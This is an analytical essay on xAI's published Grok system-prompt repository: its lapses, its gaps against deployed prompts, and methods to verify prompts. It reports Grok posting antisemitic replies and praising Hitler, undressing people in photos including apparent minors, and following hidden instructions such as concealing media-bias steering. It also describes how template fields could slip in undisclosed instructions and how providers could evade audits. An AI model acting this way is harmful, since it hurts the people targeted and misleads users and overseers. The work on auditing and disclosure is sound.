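xAI fixed the other habit, taking a surname from the "MechaHitler" meme, in a separate file for Grok 4. For questions about its own identity, behavior or preferences, the new text warned Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" and told it to avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked", as Willison noticed. Users had probably found that they could get around the instruction by telling Grok to search anyway. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological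 bias in language models, has a related instruction. If Grok's searches turn up its own inappropriate or vulgar past output, it must reject that material outright. This would help keep the bot's worst posts from July out of its later answers.

Readers could follow these fixes step by step. Users had posted examples of the problem, xAI had given a cause, and the commits showed the exact words it had changed. Anyone with access to Grok 4 could then ask for its surname to see whether the fix had worked. But the public saw the new wording only after it had taken effect.

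The commits also show a change that xAI's statement left out. According to Neumann and colleagues, the commit that added the line about independent analysis also deleted one about the bot's style. That line gave the bot "a fantastic sense of dry humor" and permission to be vulgar, and told it never to "parrot the crap from context". The last instruction looks like a hasty patch for the July 8 failure, when the bot copied the tone of hostile threads. Neither of the two problems in xAI's statement explains why xAI deleted the line. Only someone who opened the commit would have known that xAI had used it.

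### The contents in November

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the repository twice in 2025. The July entry in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded that xAI had published its prompts after the May incident and had promised to update them regularly. In November, Future of Life Institute listed five kinds of prompt in the repository:

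- Grok 4 on grok.com and X
- Grok 3
- the feature on X that explains a post
- the @grok bot
- prefix prompts for Grok models that other companies use through the developer API

Grok 4 and the API prefixes had been added since the first release, but DeepSearch was not on the list. The prefixes are a useful disclosure because they show that xAI can add its own text to the system prompts other companies write for their products.

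The institute credited xAI with regularly releasing the full text of the system prompt "used across its Grok product suite", but the institute's own list has no entry for the AI personas whose prompts 404 Media found exposed.

"Regularly" was also an overstatement by then. A copy of the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, shows that as of October 24 the company had not updated the repository since September 2. The institute also dated an earlier prompt incident, in which Grok avoided criticism of Musk and Trump, to February 2024 instead of February 2025. Its inventory is reasonably reliable on what the repository contained, but not on how often xAI updated it.

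### Releases and updates

xAI did update the repository once more that month. A September 2026 copy of xAI's GitHub page gives November 18, 2025, as the date of the last update. That was one day after the company released Grok 4.1, which xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes as available in its web and mobile apps. The table compares the main Grok releases since the repository opened with its known update dates.

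| Release | Date | Updates to the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | Commits dated July 9, 12 and 15 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | None from September 3 to at least October 24 |
| Grok 4.1 | November 17, 2025 | Update on November 18 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | None for about three months |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | None for about five months |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | None for 232 days |
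| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | None for 267 days |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21, 2026 | None known for 307 days |

By September 10, 2026, xAI had not updated the repository for 296 days, after maintaining it for only about six months. SourcePulse independently supports the November 2025 date for the last update, since its page from about May 2026 listed the last commit as six months old.

xAI was still active on GitHub. It updated seven of its nine public repositories in 2026, including three on September 10. Only the code for Grok-1 had gone longer without an update than the prompts, and xAI had little reason to revise that old model, which it had released for free in 2024. In July 2026, xAI published the code and prompts for Grok Build.

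In its promise, xAI also invited the public to comment. People can do this on GitHub by opening an issue (a comment or complaint) or a pull request (a proposed edit). Between late October 2025 and September 2026, open issues rose from 46 to 66 and open pull requests from 25 to 27. SourcePulse counted three new issues in the 30 days before its check and rated the repository's responsiveness as "Inactive". People were still commenting on prompts that were months old, and there is little sign that anyone at the company was dealing with the comments.

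### What an update date can show

An update date shows the day of the latest change, but not whether xAI replaced the whole prompt or corrected a typo. The timing of the November 18 update suggests that xAI was posting the prompt for Grok 4.1, but doesn't prove it.

A lack of updates after November 18 could mean either that xAI broke its promise to post changes to its prompts or that it made no changes.

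For the chat app, that is very hard to believe. The Grok 4 prompt in *Don't Change My View* identifies the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. It lists the apps that offer Grok 3 and Grok 4, explains which subscription a user needs, and states that xAI has no other products. Text like this goes out of date with almost every launch. By September 2026 the company had discontinued both models, released a coding tool and changed its own name. Software could insert a model's name automatically, but someone would still have had to rewrite the rest or let Grok give customers false information.

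The case is weaker for the @grok bot. Its instructions deal more with how to write a reply, so xAI could have kept them through several models. But the company changed the bot's prompt at least three times in one week of July 2025, so ten months without an edit would be a marked departure from that pace.

There is also some weak direct evidence of new text. *Grok 4.3 Beta System Prompt* (2026), an unofficial copy dated April 27, 2026, tells the model that it has a remote computer for carrying out tasks and a set of "skills" to use. xAI has not confirmed the text. If it is genuine, xAI gave Grok a substantial set of instructions that it did not post in the repository.

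There is no known later update or official explanation for the lapse. xAI may have decided to stop. The files had to be updated by hand, so the updates may also have ended without a decision, for example because the person responsible moved to other work. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 doesn't explain why the lapse began, because the updates had ended almost three months earlier.

xAI left the repository online without marking it as archived, and its description was still "Prompts for our Grok chat assistant", so a visitor could easily take the files for the current prompts. SourcePulse's summary, for example, describes the repository as "actively updated", although the automatic check further down the same page lists the last commit as six months old.

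In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its chat products. He did not explain why he left out xAI, whose old prompts were still public. He is unlikely to have forgotten the repository, since he had linked to its commits in July 2025. But by April its newest file was five months old, and Grok was using newer models.

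## How the published prompts compared with those in use

Even an up-to-date repository would not show whether Grok was receiving the prompts in it, and in July 2025 the @grok bot was not. On July 12, xAI quoted the old instructions that it blamed for the bot's antisemitic replies. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that one of these lines, about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts.

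So anyone who opened the repository during the 16 hours when the old lines were live did not see the prompt Grok was using. xAI might have preferred to blame a stray instruction rather than its model, but it had little reason to invent one that exposed a gap in its disclosure. Readers can easily check Willison's part of the argument in the commit history.

How long the mismatch lasted is less clear, because xAI has not said when the bot previously used the lines. If it last used them before the repository opened in mid-May, the published prompt may have been accurate until the July 7 update. If it used them between mid-May and July, the repository had already been wrong once without anyone noticing.

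### Innocent explanations for the missing lines

The gap doesn't prove that xAI hid anything, because it posted prompts manually and someone could have forgotten to post a new version. But forgetting can't explain the gap in July if nobody at xAI knew the old lines were back, as the company's account implies.

A better explanation is that separate code added the old lines after filling in the template. This fits eWeek's report that the update "appended" instructions. The template and its copy on GitHub would have stayed the same, so the automatic updates Willison recommended could have missed the problem if they had copied only the template.

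xAI's restructuring of the system after the failure may have closed the gap, but outsiders can't confirm it. xAI published the bot's new prompt without describing the code that assembles it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* noted the lack of system maps or detailed documentation that would let outsiders see how xAI actually controls the model.

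The published files contain signs of other text that readers couldn't see. In the copies on Volcengine, the template for the button that explains a post includes a reminder to follow the citation guide "as previously instructed", but that file contains no earlier instruction about citations. The names of the bot's file and the DeepSearch file both contain the word "summarizer", which suggests that each covers only the last stage of a longer process. The Grok 3 chat template also has an empty conditional section for a model that can read images. xAI may have always left it blank or may have emptied it before publication.

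Still, the published templates were probably similar to the prompts in use. On July 11, 2025, Willison posted a copy of a Grok 4 chat prompt on GitHub (simonw, 2025). It shares long passages with the Grok 3 template from May, including the statement that xAI has no other products. It also contains, word for word, the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had published for the bot a few days earlier. The page doesn't give the text's origin, but if it came from the running product, xAI was not simply publishing a sanitized version. A commenter thought the copy was incomplete because it lacked the tool specifications, which describe the tools a model can call and how to call them.

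Researchers who work with unofficial copies of system prompts often can't confirm that the copies match the prompts in use. *AISPA* (2026), a study of system prompts from commercial AI products, relied on leaked and user-submitted texts. It found high overlap between copies of the same product's prompt in several collections, but could not confirm that they matched the production versions. Copies can also agree because one collector took the text from another.

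### Grok 4 Heavy

A second report of concealment from the same week, about Grok 4 Heavy, is much less convincing. xAI then sold Heavy only on a $300-a-month plan. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, passed on an account from an anonymous Heavy user. The user asked for the system prompt and, after more than a minute and a half, got a reply that Heavy was unable to show it. The user then asked whether Heavy's instructions forbade this, and the reply was yes.

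That looked bad for xAI, because its co-founder Igor Babuschkin had once written, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason," and added that users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do. His post was no longer on X by the time of the Heavy report.

Willison then added two corrections to his note about the report. The first was that Heavy's prompt apparently contained formatting tags that the website couldn't display properly, so text could vanish from the screen without anyone deciding to hide it. This removes most of the evidence that xAI was hiding the prompt. The second concerned another user's screenshot of Heavy producing what looked like a Grok prompt. Heavy might have found that text by searching the web, in which case it was the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, so the screenshot doesn't establish that anyone had seen Heavy's prompt. Heavy's "yes" to a leading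 question about its instructions is weak evidence too.

The second correction also creates a problem for anyone checking the repository by questioning Grok. Once xAI has published a prompt, a model with a search tool can find it and repeat it, so a match between Grok's answer and the repository doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use.

Willison (2026) later found a real instruction against disclosure in Grok Build, xAI's coding tool. Grok Build sometimes gives part of a job to subagents, which are helper models with their own prompts. The subagent prompt included an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user, while the main prompt had no such instruction. xAI had published both files, so anyone could read the subagent prompt despite the instruction.

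### The leaked personas

Grok also used persona prompts that xAI had apparently never posted before Grok's website leaked them in August 2025. 404 Media quoted the prompt for a "crazy conspiracist", which included the line, "Most people would call you a lunatic, but you sincerely believe you are correct." OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the first press reports under August 18.

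The repository almost certainly did not include the persona prompts. None of the four files in the May release was for a persona, and the Future of Life Institute's November inventory listed none. xAI could have added a persona file and deleted it between those dates, but the file would have remained in the commit history.

This was an omission rather than a mismatch, and its seriousness depends on which personas people could use. MediaPost's *xAI Developing 'Conspiracy Theorist' Companions, And More* described several of them, including the conspiracist, as prototypes that could soon become available. A promise to publish Grok's prompts doesn't obviously cover unfinished products. The omission of Ani, the romantic anime character, is harder to excuse, since 404 Media called her a flagship and the May promise had no exception for characters. A user who chooses a conspiracy theorist presumably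 expects conspiracy theories, but may not expect xAI to have told the model to believe them sincerely.

### How a template can stay the same while the prompt changes

xAI could also change Grok's instructions without leaving anything out of the repository or falling behind on updates. The Grok 3 chat template has a field for the date, and nothing in the file restricts that field to a date. In this invented example, someone changes the software that fills it in:

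```
Published line:    The current date is {{ time }}.

Monday's value:    July 7, 2025
Model receives:    The current date is July 7, 2025.

Tuesday's value:   July 8, 2025. On taxes, favor lower rates
Model receives:    The current date is July 8, 2025. On taxes, favor lower rates.
```

On Tuesday the model has a political instruction that it didn't have on Monday. The template is the same on both days, so there is no edit to commit, and a reader who compares the live template with the one on GitHub will find no difference.

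The other fields leave more room for unpublished instructions. One holds the user's preferred style, and the template introduces it with a sentence attributing the preference to the user. If xAI put its own text there, the model would treat the company's instruction as the user's preference. The software inserts whatever text the dynamic_prompt field holds, so xAI could add instructions there without presenting them as the user's. Either field could supply a persona that doesn't appear in the published chat template, even though the template itself is accurate. There is no evidence that xAI has used any field this way.

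In December 2024, Willison reported a security researcher's finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. None of the four templates from May 2025 has a field labeled for any of these details. xAI may have stopped including them, or may have supplied them through dynamic_prompt or separate code.

The recommendation code that X has made public has the same weakness. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the 2025 version and found 13 points where the running system depends on something outside the release, such as a model or a configuration value. The release also leaves out the prompts and weights of Grok, which X uses to help moderate and rank posts. They sort components into four classes:

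- Both the logic and its values are public.
- The logic is public, but the values come from elsewhere.
- Only the request to an outside service or model is public.
- The code gives a name and nothing more.

By that standard, the fixed sentences in Grok's templates belong in the first class, and the conditions that switch sections on and off belong in the second. The dynamic_prompt field is closest to the third, since readers can see that text is inserted there but can't see the text itself.

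xAI could fix much of this cheaply by publishing a rule for each field. The date field could accept only a date, for example, and the style field only text that the user had typed. For dynamic_prompt, xAI could list every passage that its software might insert. Outsiders would still have to trust that the software followed the rules.

### Ways to verify a published prompt

A check that catches a company forgetting to upload a prompt may be useless if the company lies. The table compares how well several methods detect three ways a published prompt can be wrong.

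| Method | Staff forget to post an edit | Separate code adds lines | The company posts a false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic posting of the template | Reveals it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Automatic posting of the complete text | Reveals it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| Signed log of the complete text | Reveals it if the software signs automatically | Same | Leaves proof if the real text comes out |
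| Secure hardware | Reveals it | Reveals it if the hardware covers that code | Makes it much harder |
| Outside auditor with access | Reveals it at the next check | Same | Likely reveals it |
| Statistical test of the answers | May reveal it | May reveal it | May reveal it |

Automatic posting, in which the software that deploys a prompt also publishes it, would give readers a dated record of each version. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on efforts to govern AI through its instructions, lists frequent edits among the reasons it is hard to reconstruct which prompt was active at a given time. To catch a case like July's, the software would have to post the text after all other programs had made their changes, with users' private details removed. There is no sign that xAI automated its updates before they stopped in November 2025.

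A signed log makes it harder for the company to change its claim later about which prompt it was using. The company runs the prompt through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes completely if even a comma is changed. It then signs the code, adds the time and enters it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on undisclosed steering of language models, proposes a log like this for changes to the policies that govern a running model.

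But a signature identifies the signer without showing that the signer is honest. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on proving what a commercial model has computed, objects that a signed receipt comes from the same party whose cheating it is supposed to expose. xAI could sign one prompt and run another. The log would matter mainly if a whistleblower or a court later produced the real prompt, because xAI could not then dispute what it had published.

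### Proof from hardware

Secure hardware is meant to provide evidence that doesn't rest on the company's word alone. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that runs a program and signs a statement about what it ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the hardware hashes the model's weights once, at startup. It can then certify that this model produced a given output from given inputs and a given system prompt. The owner may keep the prompt private and publish only a hash for comparison. If the prompt were public, anyone could compute its hash and check whether it matched.

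Grok's templates would complicate this, because a complete prompt contains the date and perhaps a user's preferences, so its hash would differ from chat to chat. xAI could instead have the hardware certify the fixed text and treat the fields separately, but then someone could still slip an instruction into the date field. So the sealed area would have to include the code that fills in the fields, and xAI would have to publish that code or let someone inspect it.

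Using the hardware also requires some trust. *FlashProve-Next* notes that users must rely on the chip maker's keys and firmware, and *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) adds that the provider has to set up the system correctly. A purely mathematical proof would avoid much of this, but with a large overhead. *FlashProve-Next* puts the overhead of an earlier proof system, the most efficient its authors know of, at roughly 71 to 93 times what a server normally takes to process the input.

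Large AI services have not yet adopted the hardware approach for their main products. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they are running, Google and Amazon sell secure computing but don't offer it through their main AI model services, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such an option. The survey estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing systems.

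### An auditor inside the company

An outside auditor could examine the code that runs between the template and the model, since no prompt file contains it. Bekavac and Mayer's method, which starts from what users see and traces each component back to whatever produced it, would suit this task. Inside xAI, the auditor could take one of the bot's replies, find the complete prompt behind it and trace every line to the file or program that supplied it.

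The audit's result would depend heavily on its timing. Bekavac and Mayer excluded code that the running system never reaches, which was sensible because X's release still contained leftovers from 2023. The old instructions for Grok may well have been in such code until the night of July 7. An auditor in June could therefore have ignored them and correctly certified the published prompt as accurate. To catch the problem, the auditor would have had to repeat the check after each update, or xAI would have had to run it automatically.

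*Attestable Audits* (2025) suggests a way for users to confirm that the model they are talking to is the one that was audited. The auditor runs the test on the model inside secure hardware, which signs the result together with hashes of the model and the test. For a product like Grok, the hashes would also have to cover the system prompt, since a new instruction can make the same model behave badly after a good result.

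### Statistical tests from outside

The remaining method needs no cooperation from the company. Levin and colleagues proposed it in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025), originally to help people find out whether someone else was using their prompt without permission. Their test, Prompt Detective, compares two sets of answers, one produced under a known prompt and the other by the system under suspicion. *Don't Change My View* describes the procedure:

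1. Choose a set of questions and put each one to both systems several times.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the embeddings for each system and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, a measure of how closely they point in the same direction.
4. For each question, mix the answers from both systems and deal them at random into two new groups. Calculate the similarity again, and repeat this many times.
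5. Count how often a random deal gives a similarity as low as the real one. That share is the p-value. If it is below 5 percent, conclude that the prompts differ.

The shuffling shows how much two groups of answers differ by chance. If both systems have the same prompt, the real groups should differ about as much as the shuffled ones typically do. If the prompts differ, the real groups should be further apart than nearly all the shuffled ones. A high p-value means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference, so it doesn't prove that a published prompt is the one in use.

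*Don't Change My View* adapted the test to look for ideological steering over time. Its experiments paired the Grok 4 prompt from xAI's repository with a version that the researchers had rewritten to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The test detected the difference in all 37 comparisons of differing prompts and raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons of identical ones. Across all the experiments, which also covered two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, it missed 10 of 454 differences and raised 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons of identical prompts.

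These results are very good, but the Grok result rests on a single altered prompt with an obvious slant. The researchers noted that they couldn't use the actual prompt from the South Africa episode because xAI had never released it. The test can also be too sensitive. Levin and colleagues found that even a typing error in a prompt, which doesn't warrant an alarm, could produce a detectable difference. Repeated testing also adds false alarms. At the 5 percent threshold, someone who tested an unchanged chatbot once a day would expect about 18 a year.

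The test would be harder to run on the live @grok bot than in the experiment. An outsider would need a reference, most likely the same Grok model running the published template through the developer API. But the bot also reads threads and search results, which change from hour to hour, and xAI can add its own text to API prompts. Either could make the answers differ even if the published template were accurate. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a related test that requires full access to a reference model. It also warns that a provider might recognize test questions and send them to a different model, so the questions should look like ordinary traffic.

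Continuous monitoring compares a service with its own past, so it doesn't need a separate reference. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used the numerical scores that some services return for possible next words. The researchers checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. A similar method might show roughly when something in Grok had changed, but it wouldn't work on the public bot, which posts only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats a new system prompt, like further training or compression of the model, as a change that a monitor might detect.

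A monitor of this kind therefore can't easily distinguish a prompt edit from a model replacement. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* argues that outside observation alone generally can't establish which part of a system is responsible for a behavior. To find out, testers need an answer from the company. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes asking two providers about suspected changes. Both replied that they could not share details.

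## What researchers and reporters learned from the published prompts

Even if xAI won't confirm that Grok ever received the exact text of an old prompt, outsiders can give that text to the model themselves and see how the answers change. Reporters at The New York Times did this for an analysis of Grok's politics published in September 2025.

### The Times reruns Grok's prompts

The reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the developer API, according to The Decoder. The questions came from NORC, a survey research organization at the University of Chicago. In each round the reporters gave Grok one of the system prompts xAI had used since May, to approximate how Grok behaved when that prompt was in use. WBUR (2025), which discussed the article with the Times reporter Kate Conger, described a study of thousands of answers. With so few questions and prompts, the reporters must have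 asked each question many times, which they needed to do because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

The table combines results from The Decoder and from heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

| Prompt | What xAI had changed | How Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | Restored the usual prompt after the South Africa episode | Would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
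| July 6 | Added the line welcoming politically incorrect claims | Linked the left to more violent incidents |
| July 8 | Removed that line | Moved well to the left overall; called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
| July 11 | Added a warning not to "blindly trust" mainstream media | Moved right again, on more than half the questions by this point; counted two genders |

After xAI added the line, Grok's answers moved to the right. They moved left after xAI deleted it, and right again after the next set of instructions. These reversals are the most persuasive evidence that the prompts shifted the answers, because a change in the model might have explained a rightward drift alone over the summer. heise dates the leftward move only to the update immediately after the antisemitic posts, which is consistent with the deletion on the night of July 8.

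Grok's answers on government and the economy moved to the right. On social topics such as abortion, The Decoder reports that Grok still leaned left, while heise reports that its answers moved further left over the period. Either result is odd. People usually call a remark politically incorrect when it concerns race or sex, so someone who had read only the new line would have expected answers on social questions to change most. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). He pointed out that Grok criticizes Musk every day.

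The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. On the same questions, it gave much more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports this if both versions used the same model and xAI added no text of its own to the business version. The second condition may not hold, because xAI's repository includes prefixes that it can attach to other companies' prompts.

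### What the Times could not separate

Neither summary of the analysis identifies the model that answered the questions. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 as its main model on July 9, in the middle of the period. If the reporters used one model throughout, the prompts caused the differences, but some rounds paired an old prompt with a model that had never run on it. If they changed models, the July results reflect both the prompt changes and the model change.

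The API test also left out most of the context of a public reply. In June the live bot replied to a user that right-wing violence had been more frequent and deadly, but in the Times's test with the May 16 prompt, Grok responded that it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". xAI may have edited the prompt in between, but it is at least as likely that search results or the thread influenced the live bot's reply.

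xAI has never published the full prompt that the @grok bot received during the 16-hour failure, so the Times could test the edits made before and after the failure but could not recreate the failure itself.

One of the newspaper's best-known examples shows how hard it is to predict Grok's answers from its prompt. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his favorite subjects. None of the July instructions The Decoder describes mentions birth rates. xAI may have used another instruction, a general push to the right may have been enough to raise the topic, or the two answers may have differed by chance. The sequence suggests that Musk's complaint led to a change, but the published text doesn't show how.

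### The same model with a different prompt

Researchers have more control than reporters because they can keep the model fixed and change only the text. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues tested six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They identified the user as a member of one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or union leaders, and asked the model to describe each of the 50. They put the user's group in the system prompt in some runs and in the user's message in others.

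A second program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the highest score any audience received and subtracted the lowest. A large gap means that the model's description depended heavily on who was asking. They averaged the gaps over all the groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
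|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

A positive number means that a model's answers varied more by audience when the system prompt identified the user than when users introduced themselves. Five of the six models had positive numbers, and the larger model in each pair had the higher one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude described centrists as defenders of a status quo that exploits workers. When it identified the user as a nationalist, Claude wrote that centrists lack courage. When the users introduced themselves, both got nearly the same bland description of moderate voters.

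The effect extended to decisions. In one of 40 scenarios, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked four patients for an organ transplant. When the system prompt rather than the user's message identified the user as Black, the model changed the order of two patients and imitated Black slang, although the user's race had no bearing on which patient needed the organ.

However, the two versions differed in more than placement. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, while the user's message only stated the identity. Some of the gap must come from that extra instruction. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that a short addition to a system prompt can change how a model describes political groups than that placement alone can. The study did not test any version of Grok. The closest parallel in Grok's templates is the blank fields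 that software can fill with information about a user.

An experiment in *Don't Change My View*, by Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett, is more relevant to the July edits than their test with Grok's own prompt. They prompted three models from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer as believers in a conspiracy theory, letting the belief influence their answers without mentioning it. The questions were about politics in general. The test detected 185 of 186 of these prompt changes and raised 2 false alarms in 114 comparisons of identical prompts.

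xAI's July instruction to assume that the media are biased also came with a direction not to repeat this to the user. Someone reading a single answer might notice nothing, but the experiment suggests that an instruction of this kind can leave a measurable trace across many answers. The test can't tell which way the answers moved, or how far. For that, someone has to score their politics, as the Times did.

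Even a careful comparison of Grok's answers cannot show why they differ if researchers lack the current prompt. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3, from February 2026, and Grok 4.3, from July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first test question and to the first message pressing it for a view. Grok 4.3 gave a position to 34 percent of strongly liberal users at the first question. It also no longer adjusted its answers to suit liberals, though it still did so for conservatives.

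The researchers then asked the models about gun control without telling them the user's views on it. Only Grok 4.3's answers followed the user's identity in the abortion debate. The study shows that Grok's behavior changed between the releases, but not why. xAI posted no new prompts in the repository during those months, so readers could not check whether it had changed Grok's instructions along with the model.

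### Willison's two lines

On July 10, 2025, two days after Grok praised Hitler, Willison quoted the published prompt's instruction to assume media bias and its line welcoming politically incorrect claims, and called them his "best guess" at the root of the problem. On July 12, xAI blamed three other instructions, none of which had ever been in the repository, and Willison added a correction to his post.

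His guess had been sensible, because xAI had added both lines only days before the posts and deleted one of them as soon as the trouble started. The lines also seemed to fit Musk's complaints that Grok was too liberal. NPR also connected the posts with the line about politically incorrect claims, and PolitiFact quoted both lines when it explained why Grok kept misbehaving.

The repository contained lines that plausibly explained Grok's behavior and whose timing fit, and nothing in it indicated that anything was missing. Without it, Willison would have had to say that the cause was unknown, but instead he had a specific explanation that was probably wrong, or at best incomplete. Publishing nothing would have been less informative overall, but it would not have directed anyone to the wrong lines.

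Willison may also have been partly right. The published lines were in the prompt when the update brought the old ones back, and several instructions encouraging similar behavior could have had a combined effect. xAI didn't report testing that combination. Only the company knows the complete text, so outsiders have to trust its conclusion, which replaced a guess based on public evidence.

Some news reports repeated the first explanation for the July posts even after it had been corrected. In its September summary of the Times analysis, The Decoder still said Grok had praised Hitler "after being told to be 'politically incorrect'", without mentioning the unpublished lines. eWeek reported that xAI had blamed a rogue employee for the July posts, but xAI had given that explanation for the May incident. eWeek also reported that xAI had told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's own posts. Readers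 can check that claim in the repository, where the published prompts contain no such instruction. In mid-July xAI added an instruction telling Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

### Can a prompt do this to a well-trained model?

Ian Bicking, a programmer, objected to Willison's diagnosis on different grounds, and his objection applies equally to xAI's. He thought it credulous to blame a prompt edit at all, because a small edit doesn't turn other companies' models into Nazis or get them to plan a rape. Willison quoted him, called the point astute, and added that even if the edit did cause Grok's behavior, how easily it happened suggested that xAI was much less careful about safety than other companies.

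Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, had similar doubts. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, he said he would deal with hateful output in post-training or with a program that screens replies. He said that if one line in a prompt was all that prevented such output, that would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape". He thought a change in training was a more likely cause than the deleted line.

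Messing spoke before xAI named the three unpublished instructions, so he too was judging the wrong text. The speed of the change also counts against his explanation, since retraining is slow even for a single false belief, as Guzdial had told 404 Media in May. Musk announced an improved Grok on July 4, so new training could have arrived that week, but xAI later told House members that it had not changed the model.

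An experiment with a different company's model helps to sort this out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on data that could lead it to adopt a Hitler persona. The model's weights stayed the same, and only the system prompt changed:

| System prompt | How often the model identified itself as Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| An instruction to be funny when roleplaying | 69% |
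| An instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying | 0% |

None of these instructions refers to Nazis, yet a harmless request for humor more than doubled the rate, while a request that sounds at least as risky brought it to zero. So xAI could be right that its three instructions about tone and engagement triggered the posts, even though none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. But the instruction to be funny had this effect on a model whose training had already made it likely to call itself Hitler. That fits Bicking's doubt that a prompt edit alone was to blame, because the strength of the tendency a prompt brings out depends on the model's training.

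The experiment doesn't show that Grok had a similar tendency, because the researchers deliberately used training data that produces one, and there is no evidence that xAI did. The system prompts also had no clear pattern of effect on other bad behavior, with misaligned answers to a separate set of questions ranging from 3 to 19 percent. Still, the experiment shows how a prompt and a model's training can both contribute to a failure. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models first learn from unfiltered internet text, and that the change to Grok's instructions seemed to have encouraged it to reproduce the toxic part. He added that models don't "precisely understand" their prompts.

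Musk came closer to Bicking's view than his company did. On the day xAI's apology said the model was not at fault, he blamed "garbage" at the foundation model level. In the same post, which Maginative reproduced, he wrote that xAI's next foundation model, V7, "should be much better". A day later he wrote that the internet held a mountain of left-wing rubbish and a smaller one of right-wing rubbish, with little in between.

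xAI may have been explaining what set the bot off and Musk why it was so easy to set off, but the two explanations have different implications for disclosure. If the model's training was a large part of the problem, the repository covered only the part that xAI could fix quickly. Musk's remedy was new training, and readers would learn nothing about that from an edited prompt.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* notes that researchers can no longer query Grok 3, the model that wrote the July posts, so outsiders can't fully test Bicking's objection or repeat xAI's tests on the bot, whatever the company publishes now. If Grok 3 were still available, they could test the objection fairly cheaply by giving the three instructions xAI has published to several companies' models, showing each model the same hostile threads and counting the hateful replies. If only Grok gave hateful replies,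 Bicking would be right that other models resist such edits, and Willison's criticism of safety at xAI would look justified.

Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions is a clearer case of behavior that the prompt didn't call for. According to The Decoder, the official prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic and didn't tell it to consult Musk. This made a secret order from Musk less likely and suggested to researchers that the behavior came from the model's own reasoning, which xAI later blamed too. Researchers still had to assume that xAI had published the full prompt this time.

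### The image scandal

In late December 2025, Grok began granting large numbers of requests from X users to alter other people's photos, often to undress women or put them in bikinis. Fortune (2026) reported that it was still accepting requests for a "transparent bikini" on January 6. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, analyzed 20,000 images that Grok generated during the week of Christmas and New Year. In two percent of them, someone in the picture looked no older than 18. In 30 of those, the nonprofit saw girls or young women wearing bikinis or transparent clothing.

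According to a copy of its safety instructions that circulates online, Grok should assume good intent and should not take the words "teenage" or "girl" to necessarily mean that someone is underage. This is defensible in a text chat, since some teenagers are 18 or 19 and many people call adult women girls, but with a stranger's photo the same presumption could lead Grok to treat a child as an adult. Reporters could have asked xAI whether the image feature received these instructions and whether they had contributed to the problem.

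Reporters could use the published prompts to ask xAI more precise questions, but the company didn't have to respond and was unlikely to. Fortune and other news organizations got automated replies to their requests for comment.

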